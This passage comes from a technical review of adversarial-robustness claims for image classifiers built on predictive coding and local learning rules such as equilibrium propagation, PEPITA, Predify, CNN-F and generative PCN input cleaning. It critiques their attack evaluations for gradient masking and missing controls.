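These results would be hard to apply to images even if every baseline were matched. Adding one link to a graph brings in all of a neighbour's features at once, whereas an attack on a CIFAR-10 image coordinates thousands of tiny changes. The graph networks had only two layers and were trained with 60 to 140 labelled nodes, and small differences in training can matter a great deal in that setting. Their training also used the whole graph, including the features and links of the test nodes, while an image classifier is trained without its test images.

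### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation is a close relative of predictive coding, and researchers have tested it against much stronger attacks on images. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, used a network in which every layer also receives feedback from the layer above. To train it, they hold the image fixed and let the activities settle. They then let the network settle twice more, once with a weak nudge towards the target and once with an equal nudge away from it. For two connected units i and j, the weight changes in proportion to

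(s_i⁺ s_j⁺ − s_i⁻ s_j⁻) / 2β,

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the settled activities under the two nudges and β is the nudge's strength. The rule needs only the activities of the two units. Unlike a discriminative PCN, this network also relies on its feedback at test time, so an attacker has to differentiate through the settling steps.

The network had four convolutional layers and a separate output layer. Mansingh and colleagues compared it with a feedforward network of similar size trained with backpropagation, the same feedforward network with adversarial training, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. The adversarial training limited the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) to 0.5 or 1.0. The table gives accuracies as fractions, and the "attacked" columns show averages over four kinds of attack and all their strengths.

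| Network | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Vision transformer | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial training, 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

On this measure, equilibrium propagation comes close to adversarial training without losing clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the average is a poor measure of robustness. A classifier that scores 0.9 under a weak attack and 0 under a strong one averages 0.45, but its robust accuracy is 0. The average here combines budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, two norms, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and trades off the size of the change against its success. It also seems to include results that raise every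 network's score. A plain average of the 16 attacked CIFAR-10 results in the detailed tables is 0.49 for equilibrium propagation, 0.26 for backpropagation, and 0.50 and 0.53 for adversarial training.

AutoAttack at 8/255 is the most useful single test. On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracies are 0.15 for equilibrium propagation, 0.05 for backpropagation, and 0.21 and 0.36 for the adversarially trained networks. However, equilibrium propagation's four AutoAttack results are identical, digit for digit, to its four results under PGD in a different norm. This is probably a copying error, so the 0.15 is unreliable. The CIFAR-100 results do not have this problem:

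| AutoAttack budget on CIFAR-100 | Backpropagation | Equilibrium propagation | Adversarial training, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 3/255 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 5/255 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 8/255 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Equilibrium propagation helps at small budgets, but at 8/255 it does no better than ordinary backpropagation, while adversarial training keeps a large lead.

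Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, networks trained with equilibrium propagation had an accuracy of 0.47 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 0.13 for backpropagation. The test used only 600 images, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Some of the gain in robustness therefore seems real, at least against weaker attackers.

Mansingh and colleagues also looked for gradient masking. They ran PGD through 10 to 70 settling steps, and the attack got stronger with more settling steps before levelling off at about 60. If settling had destroyed the gradient, more settling steps should have made the attack weaker. Few studies of settling networks include this sensible check. But each PGD attack had only 20 steps, and the study doesn't include transfer attacks.

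The attacks seem not to have been at full strength. The ordinary backpropagation network kept 0.11 accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the largest PGD attack and 0.05 under AutoAttack at 8/255, whereas Boytsov and colleagues reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to zero with PGD at that budget. The adversarially trained networks also scored higher under the mildest attacks than on clean images, for example 0.85 against 0.82. If an image must be classified correctly both before and after the attack, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so the two figures probably come from different images or from a count that didn't require both.

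Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the learning rule. The two networks also differ in their feedback connections, and Mansingh and colleagues add batch normalisation to the backpropagation network's convolutional layers. They hypothesised that feedback would make the network robust. They also mention deep equilibrium models, which settle to a stable state but are not robust without adversarial training or other help, so settling alone does not seem to make a network robust.

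### PEPITA

PEPITA, short for "Present the Error to Perturb the Input To modulate Activity", allows a cleaner comparison because its networks are ordinary feedforward classifiers once trained. The method runs two forward passes on each training image and sends no errors backwards through the layers. After the first pass, it multiplies the output error by a fixed random matrix and adds the result to the image. The second pass uses this altered image. Each weight into a hidden unit then changes in proportion to the difference in the unit's activity between the two passes, multiplied by the weight's input in the second pass.

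Tristany Farinha, Ortner and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, some with PEPITA and others with backpropagation. They attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 77/255, almost ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, as percentages averaged over five seeds.

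| Training images | Learning rate chosen for | MNIST: backpropagation | MNIST: PEPITA | CIFAR-10: backpropagation | CIFAR-10: PEPITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean accuracy | 98.6 / 2.5 | 98.2 / 0.1 | 57.1 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 0.0 |
| Clean | Accuracy under attack | 94.2 / 92.7 | 97.7 / 97.6 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 41.8 / 41.7 |
| With PGD examples | Clean accuracy | 98.7 / 89.9 | 98.2 / 97.3 | 35.8 / 8.6 | 45.1 / 44.9 |
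| With FGSM examples | Clean accuracy | 98.9 / 86.3 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 51.6 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 41.0 |

When Tristany Farinha and colleagues chose the learning rate for clean accuracy, as is usual, neither PEPITA nor backpropagation gave any real robustness. When they chose it for accuracy under attack, PEPITA's accuracy under attack on MNIST rose from 0.1% to 97.6%, still without adversarial training. They conclude that PEPITA is intrinsically more robust than backpropagation. With adversarial training, PEPITA also lost less accuracy than backpropagation. Across 13 pairs of MNIST networks matched on clean accuracy, PGD lowered accuracy by an average of 0.26 points for PEPITA and 8.05 for backpropagation, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the difference on that dataset.

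The results are too good to accept without a stronger attack. The jump to 97.6% came from raising the learning rate from 0.255 to 0.378, which hardly affected clean accuracy. The backpropagation network jumped similarly, from 2.5% to 92.7%, when its learning rate was raised to the same value. A change in learning rate is unlikely to make an undefended network almost immune to a budget of 0.3, but it could easily disable the attack. High learning rates can lead to large weights and to gradients that round to zero, which would keep accuracy under attack almost equal to clean accuracy.

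PEPITA's results on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. The attacker can change every pixel value by almost a third of the range from black to white, yet accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. The network already misclassifies more than half of the clean images, so for this result to reflect real robustness, its correct predictions on the rest would have to be almost impossible to change. An attack with an unlimited budget, or Square Attack, would be an easy test for masking. Tristany Farinha and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, and list the lack of other attacks as a limitation.

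The proposed explanation for PEPITA's robustness is also doubtful. Backpropagation uses the same error signal at the hidden layer as gradient attacks, whereas PEPITA learns through a separate random pathway, and this difference is supposed to make its networks less vulnerable. However, the attacker's gradient depends on the trained weights, not on how they were learned. PEPITA could still produce less sensitive weights, but the separate pathway is not evidence of this.

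### Other local rules

Earlier work on feedback alignment, which sends errors back through random weights, had a related problem. Tristany Farinha and colleagues point out that in a 2019 study by Mohamed Akrout, the attacker also computed gradients through those random weights. This attack is much weaker than one that uses the network's real weights, so it makes the network look more robust than it is.

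*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes a simple remedy for spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. The attacker copies the trained weights into a network with the same layout that supports backpropagation, computes the gradient there, and uses it to create images that attack the original network. The paper reports that this strengthens attacks on locally trained networks. More generally, testers should compute the attacker's gradient through the weights that classify the image, never through the feedback used in training.

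*Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025) makes much the same argument as the one for PEPITA. Sign-symmetry sends errors back through weights that share only the signs of the forward weights. The paper fine-tunes pretrained networks with this rule and reports greater robustness to gradient-based attacks, with accuracy close to backpropagation's. It attributes the robustness to training without exact gradients, but an attacker can still compute them. A gradient-free attack would test this claim better.

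*SoftHebb* (2021) tested a network that learns without labels. Its units compete to respond to each image, and a local rule adjusts their weights. A white-box attack on this network tended to turn MNIST images into real examples of another digit, such as a 4 into a 0. When the attack targeted a network trained with backpropagation, the altered images still looked like the original digit to a person, even at a perturbation budget of 64/255. This suggests that SoftHebb relies on features closer to those people use. But only the backpropagation network was trained with labels, which may also explain the difference. The study also tested K-means and principal component analysis, which learn without labels, to see whether they could reproduce the effect.

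In *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026), networks trained with another local rule kept a stable accuracy under PGD up to a perturbation of 0.1, after which accuracy fell steadily. The comparison restricted both rules to non-negative values, which removes one possible confound. The decline at larger perturbations is expected from a working attack, but it does not rule out gradient masking at smaller ones.

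### Separating the learning rule from the architecture

Four kinds of network would be needed to separate the effects of local learning and feedback at test time:

| | Trained with backpropagation | Trained with a local rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single forward pass at test time | Ordinary classifier | Discriminative PCN, PEPITA |
| Settles at test time | Feedback network trained through its settling steps | Equilibrium propagation, generative or bidirectional PCN |

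Comparing two networks in the same row tests the learning rule, and comparing two in the same column tests the architecture. Mansingh and colleagues changed both at once by comparing the ordinary classifier with equilibrium propagation. The PEPITA study compared networks within the top row, but its attack was probably too weak. Byiringiro and colleagues also compared matched networks within the top row when they trained the networks themselves, and they found little difference under a gradient attack on CORA.

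Oliviers and colleagues tested three of the four conditions in their experiment on images with missing pixels. Changing only the learning rule made little difference, since both feedforward networks failed. The other networks seem to have done better because they could fill in the image. An adversarial attack could give a different result.

The comparison lacks a network with feedback trained by backpropagation. For equilibrium propagation, this control could be informative without a new architecture. With a weak nudge, the rule estimates the same loss gradient that backpropagation would compute through the settled network, so networks trained by the two methods should learn similar weights and be about equally robust. If they were, the feedback would explain the gain in robustness that Mansingh and colleagues found. They attacked their network by differentiating through its settling steps,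 and the same approach could be used to train it.

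## Attacks on networks with predictive feedback or input cleaning

Most of the studies that advocates cite as evidence of robustness use backpropagation to train the classifier. They use predictive coding either as feedback between the classifier's layers or as a separate network that cleans the image before classification.

### How Predify adds feedback

In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) introduced a software package that adds predictive coding feedback to an existing convolutional network. They used it on VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two classifiers already trained on ImageNet. They divided VGG16 into five blocks of layers and EfficientNetB0 into eight, and gave each block a decoder. Each decoder uses its block's activity to predict the activity of the block below, except the first block's decoder, which predicts the image.

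An image first passes forward through the classifier as usual. The activity x_n of each block n then changes over several timesteps:

x_n(t+1) = β f_n(t+1) + λ p_n(t) + (1 − β − λ) x_n(t) − α ∇E_{n−1}(t).

The update mixes four terms:

- Feedforward drive: f_n is what the block computes from the latest activity of the block below.
- Feedback: p_n is the prediction from the block above.
- Memory: x_n(t) is the block's current activity.
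- Error correction: E_{n−1} is the mean squared error of the block's own prediction of the block below, and the last term moves x_n in the direction that reduces it.

In their first experiments, including the attack tests, Choksi and colleagues set the weights on feedforward drive, feedback and error correction to β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Feedforward drive therefore has eight times as much influence as feedback. If the feedforward drive to a unit stays at 1 and the prediction from above stays at 0.5, then, ignoring error correction, the unit's activity falls from 1 to 0.95 in the first timestep and settles at about 0.944. The attacked image also stays fixed, so its altered pixels drive the first block at every timestep, and the predictions come from activities that the attack has already changed. With these settings, feedback can adjust the classifier's computation but is unlikely to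 override it.

Choksi and colleagues trained the decoders on clean images, without labels, while keeping the classifier's weights frozen. The training loss was the squared difference between each block's activity after one forward pass and the decoder's prediction of that activity. Training did not use the timesteps.

At timestep 0, the network therefore gives the same answer as the original classifier, so any later change must come from the feedback process. An earlier study shows why this control matters. In 2018, Wen and colleagues reported that predictive coding feedback raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 60% to more than 70% over six timesteps. Choksi and colleagues examined the code and found that these figures came from seven separate networks, each trained to answer at a different timestep. Small changes to the learning-rate schedule raised the feedforward baseline from about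 60% to 70%. With added normalisation layers, it reached 72%, matching the network with feedback.

### Predify's results with noise

Choksi and colleagues first added random Gaussian noise to the ImageNet validation images. The table gives accuracy in per cent before any feedback and after 15 timesteps.

| Noise level | VGG16: original | VGG16: with feedback | EfficientNetB0: original | EfficientNetB0: with feedback |
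|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63 | 71.47 | 77.29 | 75.35 |
| 0.5 | 35.61 | 38.59 | 57.66 | 56.24 |
| 0.75 | 16.69 | 18.46 | 37.11 | 41.05 |
| 1.0 | 5.59 | 7.05 | 17.03 | 23.59 |

VGG16 gained between 1.5 and 3 points at every noise level and lost almost nothing on clean images. EfficientNetB0 gained 6.6 points under the heaviest noise, but lost 1.4 points at a noise level of 0.5 and 1.9 points on clean images.

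Choksi and colleagues attribute the gains to feedback, which they say moves the network's activity on noisy images towards its activity on clean ones. The network's reconstructions of noisy images did get closer to the clean originals, even though the decoders had never trained on noise. But at a noise level of 0.5, the reconstruction error fell by only about 6% for VGG16 and by less than 1% for EfficientNetB0.

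They also used ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 19 kinds of corruption. The initial settings reduced errors for several kinds of noise but did not improve the overall score. After they tuned the settings on Gaussian noise, the overall error fell by roughly 1–2%.

### Predify's results under attack

*Predify* selected 1,000 ImageNet images for its attack tests, all of which the network classified correctly at every timestep. All the attacks were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if the network gave the image one particular wrong label. The basic iterative method (BIM), essentially PGD without the random start, limited the largest change to any pixel value. A version of PGD with random starts limited the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. HopSkipJump, a gradient-free attack that needs only the predicted label, ran on 100 images.

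The next table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the timesteps tested. The rates generally fell over successive timesteps, with a few reversals, so the highest is usually for the original classifier.

| Network and attack | Timesteps | Budget | Lowest success (%) | Highest success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, BIM | 0–4 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| VGG16, BIM | 0–4 | 0.003 | 52.4 | 56.3 |
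| VGG16, BIM | 0–4 | 0.005 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| EfficientNetB0, BIM | 0–8 | 0.003 | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| EfficientNetB0, BIM | 0–8 | 0.004 | 44.9 | 52.6 |
| EfficientNetB0, BIM | 0–8 | 0.005 | 63.7 | 73.5 |
| EfficientNetB0, BIM | 0–8 | 0.01 | 95.3 | 97.6 |
| EfficientNetB0, PGD (ℓ2) | 0–4 | 0.7 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| EfficientNetB0, PGD (ℓ2) | 0–4 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| EfficientNetB0, HopSkipJump | 0–4 | 0.05 | 14 | 17 |
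| EfficientNetB0, HopSkipJump | 0–4 | 0.1 | 68 | 75 |

The largest drop in attack success rate in the table is about 10 points, for BIM on EfficientNetB0 at a budget of 0.005. By interpolation between the rows, BIM would have this lower success rate against the original classifier at a budget of about 0.0045, so an attacker needs a perturbation about a tenth larger against the network with feedback.

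If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At that budget, BIM still caused the network to give at least 95% of the images a chosen wrong label at every timestep. An untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label, should succeed at least as often.

The tests pass some of the usual checks for gradient masking. Attack success approaches 100% as the budget grows, and the gradient attack is far stronger than the gradient-free one, which succeeded on at most 17 of 100 images at a budget of 0.05. The image selection slightly favours feedback because it excludes every image that feedback caused the network to misclassify. The HopSkipJump results differ by at most seven images, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

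Choksi and colleagues do not state whether the attack's gradients passed through all the timesteps. If the gradients covered only the first forward pass, the later timesteps were tested with a transferred attack that did not account for the feedback. Even an attack on the full computation could be incomplete, because the error-correction term is itself a gradient. Differentiating it requires second derivatives, which PyTorch, the library behind Predify, leaves out by default. The robustness gain is so small that a somewhat better attack could remove it.

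Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses". They attribute this to the fact that they avoided adversarial training and did not tune the settings for each attack, and they suggest that doing both could help. They also had difficulty extending the method to ResNets, where they could not easily find one group of settings that worked for all kinds of noise.

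### When networks rely on feedback

Alamia, Choksi and other members of the same team then studied when feedback is useful, in *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021). They froze all the weights of three networks with predictive feedback: a small one with three convolutional layers, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and an EfficientNetB0 for ImageNet. They then used an optimiser to choose how much to use each term of the update, separately for each type and level of noise.

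As the noise increased, the optimiser gave more weight to both feedback and error correction. In the two deeper networks, it used feedback mostly in the lower blocks and hardly at all in the highest ones. When each block had its own settings, feedback improved accuracy under the heaviest noise by around 6% for ResNet-18. For EfficientNetB0, the improvement was more than 20% with Gaussian noise and more than 15% with salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces random pixels with black or white. When all the blocks of ResNet-18 shared the same settings, the gain was marginal.

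These gains come from a network adjusted in advance to the noise it will face, while the feedforward version was not adjusted after training on clean images. A fairer baseline would also adapt a few of the feedforward network's values to each kind of noise, such as the averages in its normalisation layers. But in the small network, feedback also outperformed feedforward networks with larger filters, more features or more layers, so the extra parameters alone don't explain its advantage.

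The attack experiment was separate and used only the small network. Alamia and colleagues chose the settings by hand, unrolled the network for ten timesteps and ran targeted BIM and PGD attacks on it. They measured the median perturbation needed to fool each version.

Versions with strong feedback took larger perturbations to fool than the feedforward network did. One of them gave feedforward drive, feedback and memory a weight of one-third each, whereas Predify's attack tests gave feedback only one-eighth the weight of the feedforward drive. Error correction without feedback gave no clear protection, and adding it to a version with feedback made the network slightly easier to fool.

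The optimiser used error correction more as noise increased, but error correction did not help against attacks. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the error signal emphasises the perturbation. In the first layer, the error is the difference between the predicted image and the image received, so correcting it makes the layer represent the perturbed pixels more faithfully. Developers who use noise to choose a network's settings could therefore make the network easier to attack.

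Unrolling the timesteps gave the attack access to the whole computation, which is better than attacking the forward pass alone. However, both attacks used gradients, and a larger median perturbation can also mean that the gradients were harder to follow. Results from a gradient-free attack, along with clean accuracy and robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, would make the result easier to interpret. The abstract of the later journal version, *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise and adversarial attacks* (Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues, 2022), reports results on noise but none on adversarial attacks.

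### Recurrent generative feedback

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, made feedback part of the classifier's training. Their network, CNN-F, first extracts features from the image and scores each class. It then works backwards from the scores to generate the features that such an image should have, moves its own features some of the way towards them, and classifies again:

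h_new = h + η (g − h).

Here h is the current features, g the generated features and η the step size. Predify keeps feeding the image into the network at full strength, but CNN-F uses the image's features only as a starting point. With a step size of 0.1, for example, those features would have 59% of their original weight after five rounds. The generated features still depend on the attacked image, because they come from the network's first guess. Huang and colleagues feed back the scores for all the classes instead of just the winning label, so that the network doesn't commit to a wrong guess.

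Huang and colleagues use backpropagation to train CNN-F's forward and backward connections together. At every round, they compute a loss that combines classification with the accuracy of the generated features. CNN-F therefore has different weights from an ordinary classifier, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of feedback at test time.

On Fashion-MNIST, a small CNN-F trained only on clean images was more robust to FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks than an ordinary convolutional network. The advantage grew with the perturbation budget, and training with more rounds of feedback improved robustness. Accuracy on attacked images also rose from one round of feedback to the next.

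These results are hard to interpret because of how the network was attacked. Huang and colleagues attacked both the network's first output, before any feedback, and its last output, after all the rounds of feedback. The attack on the last output was weaker, so they reported the attack on the first. They attribute the weakness to the depth of the unrolled network and to operations without a usable derivative. In CNN-F, the sign of the feedback determines how a unit responds to its input, and an attacker has to approximate this switch.

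Reporting the stronger attack was the right choice, but an attack on the complete system should do at least as well as one that ignores half of it. When it does worse, the attack is probably failing to follow the gradient. The reported robustness is then mostly resistance to images designed for the first pass. That would also explain some of the improvement between rounds, because any later computation that differs enough from the first pass will get some of those images right.

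Huang and colleagues also report that CNN-F improves on an ordinary network when both use adversarial training, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This comparison is more relevant to practical defence, but to be a valid test it also needs an attack that works through the feedback. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2022, but did not include CNN-F or Predify. The most similar defence they tested, which corrects hidden activities using reconstructions, lost most of its claimed robustness. A re-test of CNN-F could follow them in trying several approximations to the gradient, along with a gradient-free attack on the final answer.

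### Cleaning images with a generative PCN

Ganjidoost and Orchard placed a generative PCN in front of an unmodified classifier. For MNIST, the PCN has 784 pixel units at the bottom, four hidden layers, and ten label units at the top, and each layer predicts the one below. To clean an attacked image, the pixel units are first clamped to it while the rest of the network settles. The pixel units are then freed and the whole network settles again, which moves the image towards what the PCN predicts. The classifier receives the resulting image.

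A network with two pixels, p_1 and p_2, and one hidden unit z shows what this can and can't remove. Suppose the hidden unit predicts that both pixels equal z, so the energy is

F = ½(p_1 − z)² + ½(p_2 − z)².

The clean image is (1, 1). If an attacker changes it to (1.2, 0.8), z settles at the pixels' average, 1. Both pixels return to 1 once they are free to change, so the cleaning removes the whole attack. If the attacker instead changes the image to (1.2, 1.2), z settles at 1.2 and every error is zero. The image then stays as it is, because the PCN removes only changes that it cannot generate.

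Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the process as an image rolling back into the valley of its original class. If the attack has pushed the image into another class's valley, cleaning moves it further towards the wrong class. However, their equations suggest that the valleys are not cleanly separated. For any values of the ten label units, the layers below can match their predictions exactly, so the energy can be zero for a continuous range of images, including some between two digits.

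#### What the 82% and 65% measure

The abstract reports that robustness improved by about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10. These are probably averages over the study's two classifiers. After cleaning, the fully connected classifier correctly labelled 81% of the MNIST images that had fooled it, and the convolutional one 84%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 48% and 83%.

These recovery rates come from the same selected images used to test the PCN's own accuracy, so they don't measure robust accuracy on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the PCN mislabels more than three-quarters of images even when they are clean. The selection left these out, so the 65% comes from an unusual minority.

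The headline figures also cover only the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that caused a wrong label, before and after cleaning. It includes only images that the PCN labelled correctly before the attack. The second and fourth rows average the results for FGSM, BIM and PGD.

| Dataset and attack | Fully connected: before | Fully connected: after | Convolutional: before | Convolutional: after |
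|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 79.9 | 15.4 | 74.0 | 11.6 |
| MNIST, other three | 29.9 | 12.3 | 22.4 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 73.0 | 38.0 | 100.0 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, other three | 80.1 | 61.7 | 76.1 | 53.2 |

Against the other three attacks on CIFAR-10, the classifiers were still wrong more than half the time after cleaning. In their list of future work, Ganjidoost and Orchard call the method ineffective against FGSM, PGD and BIM. They give the budget for these attacks as 0.75 without a unit, which probably means 0.75% of the pixel range (about 2/255), because they express another budget as a percentage.

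Carlini–Wagner images are easier to repair because the attack keeps its changes small, so they tend to lie just past the classifier's decision boundary. For example, if the linear horse-and-ship classifier discussed earlier gives a horse image a score of 0.8, an attack that stops at −0.01 lowers the score by 0.81, and removing little more than 1% of the perturbation restores the right label. An attack that uses the full budget of 8/255 lowers the score to −0.16, and cleaning has to remove about a sixth of the perturbation.

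Other results suggest that this fragility accounts for much of the recovery. A Gaussian blur also helped the classifiers recover, although less than the PCN did on average. On CIFAR-10, cleaning reduced the convolutional network's errors under Carlini–Wagner from 100% to 8% on images that the PCN had originally mislabelled, which was better than the result on images that the PCN had labelled correctly. If cleaning worked mainly by pulling images towards the right class, it should do worse on the mislabelled images, and on MNIST it did.

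#### Attacking the classifier and the PCN together

Ganjidoost and Orchard created their adversarial images by attacking the classifier alone, then passed them to the PCN. In the two-pixel example, this is like choosing (1.2, 0.8) without knowing that the system will average the pixels. An attacker who knew about the averaging would choose (1.2, 1.2). That change might do less damage per unit of budget, but all of it would reach the classifier.

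The recovery rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the PCN or doesn't adjust to it. This could be a realistic threat if the cleaning step were secret, but the attacker could still train a similar PCN on the same public data. A white-box test has to attack the combined system.

An attacker could easily start such a test with BPDA, which computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original pixels. This should work fairly well because the PCN tends to change images only slightly. The attacker could also differentiate through the settling steps or run Square Attack on the classifier's final scores.

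The design needs another control to show that predictive coding matters. The PCN learns with a local rule, but other generative networks can clean images too. An autoencoder of the same size, trained with backpropagation on the same images, would show whether the PCN's recovery rates come from its settling process or from image reconstruction in general. Training time also matters, since the PCN took about six hours to train on a tenth of the data, while the classifiers took about five minutes.

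### Why removing noise is easier than stopping an attack

Random noise spreads across all the directions in which an image can change, and a generative network can reproduce only some of them. Suppose the images that the MNIST network can generate formed a flat surface with ten dimensions, one for each label unit. If cleaning moved a noisy image to the nearest point on that surface, only the noise along those ten directions would remain. For a 784-pixel image, the remaining noise would average about 11% of its original length (the square root of 10/784). An attacker who knew the surface could put the entire perturbation along it, and cleaning would remove none of it. The real surface is curved and the PCN need not find the nearest point, but a network can still remove most random noise while giving almost no protection against an adaptive attack.

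Feedback that weakens every change by the same proportion would help about equally against noise and attacks. Predify may work partly in this way. At the heaviest noise level, feedback improved EfficientNetB0's accuracy as much as reducing the noise by about 8% would, which is close to the one-tenth reduction in effective budget under BIM. To be a useful defence, this kind of feedback has to weaken changes much more strongly, but that also weakens the differences the classifier needs to tell images apart.

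Developers can also measure noise and adjust a network to it, as Alamia and colleagues did for each noise type and level. But an attacker can choose the perturbation after the network's settings are final.

More recent work with Predify still focuses on noise. In a 2025 conference paper, Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues combined the package with GradCAM, which maps the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. Their preliminary results show that feedback can restore these maps when an image is noisy. To test adversarial robustness in the same way, researchers would have to create the altered images by attacking the network through its feedback steps.
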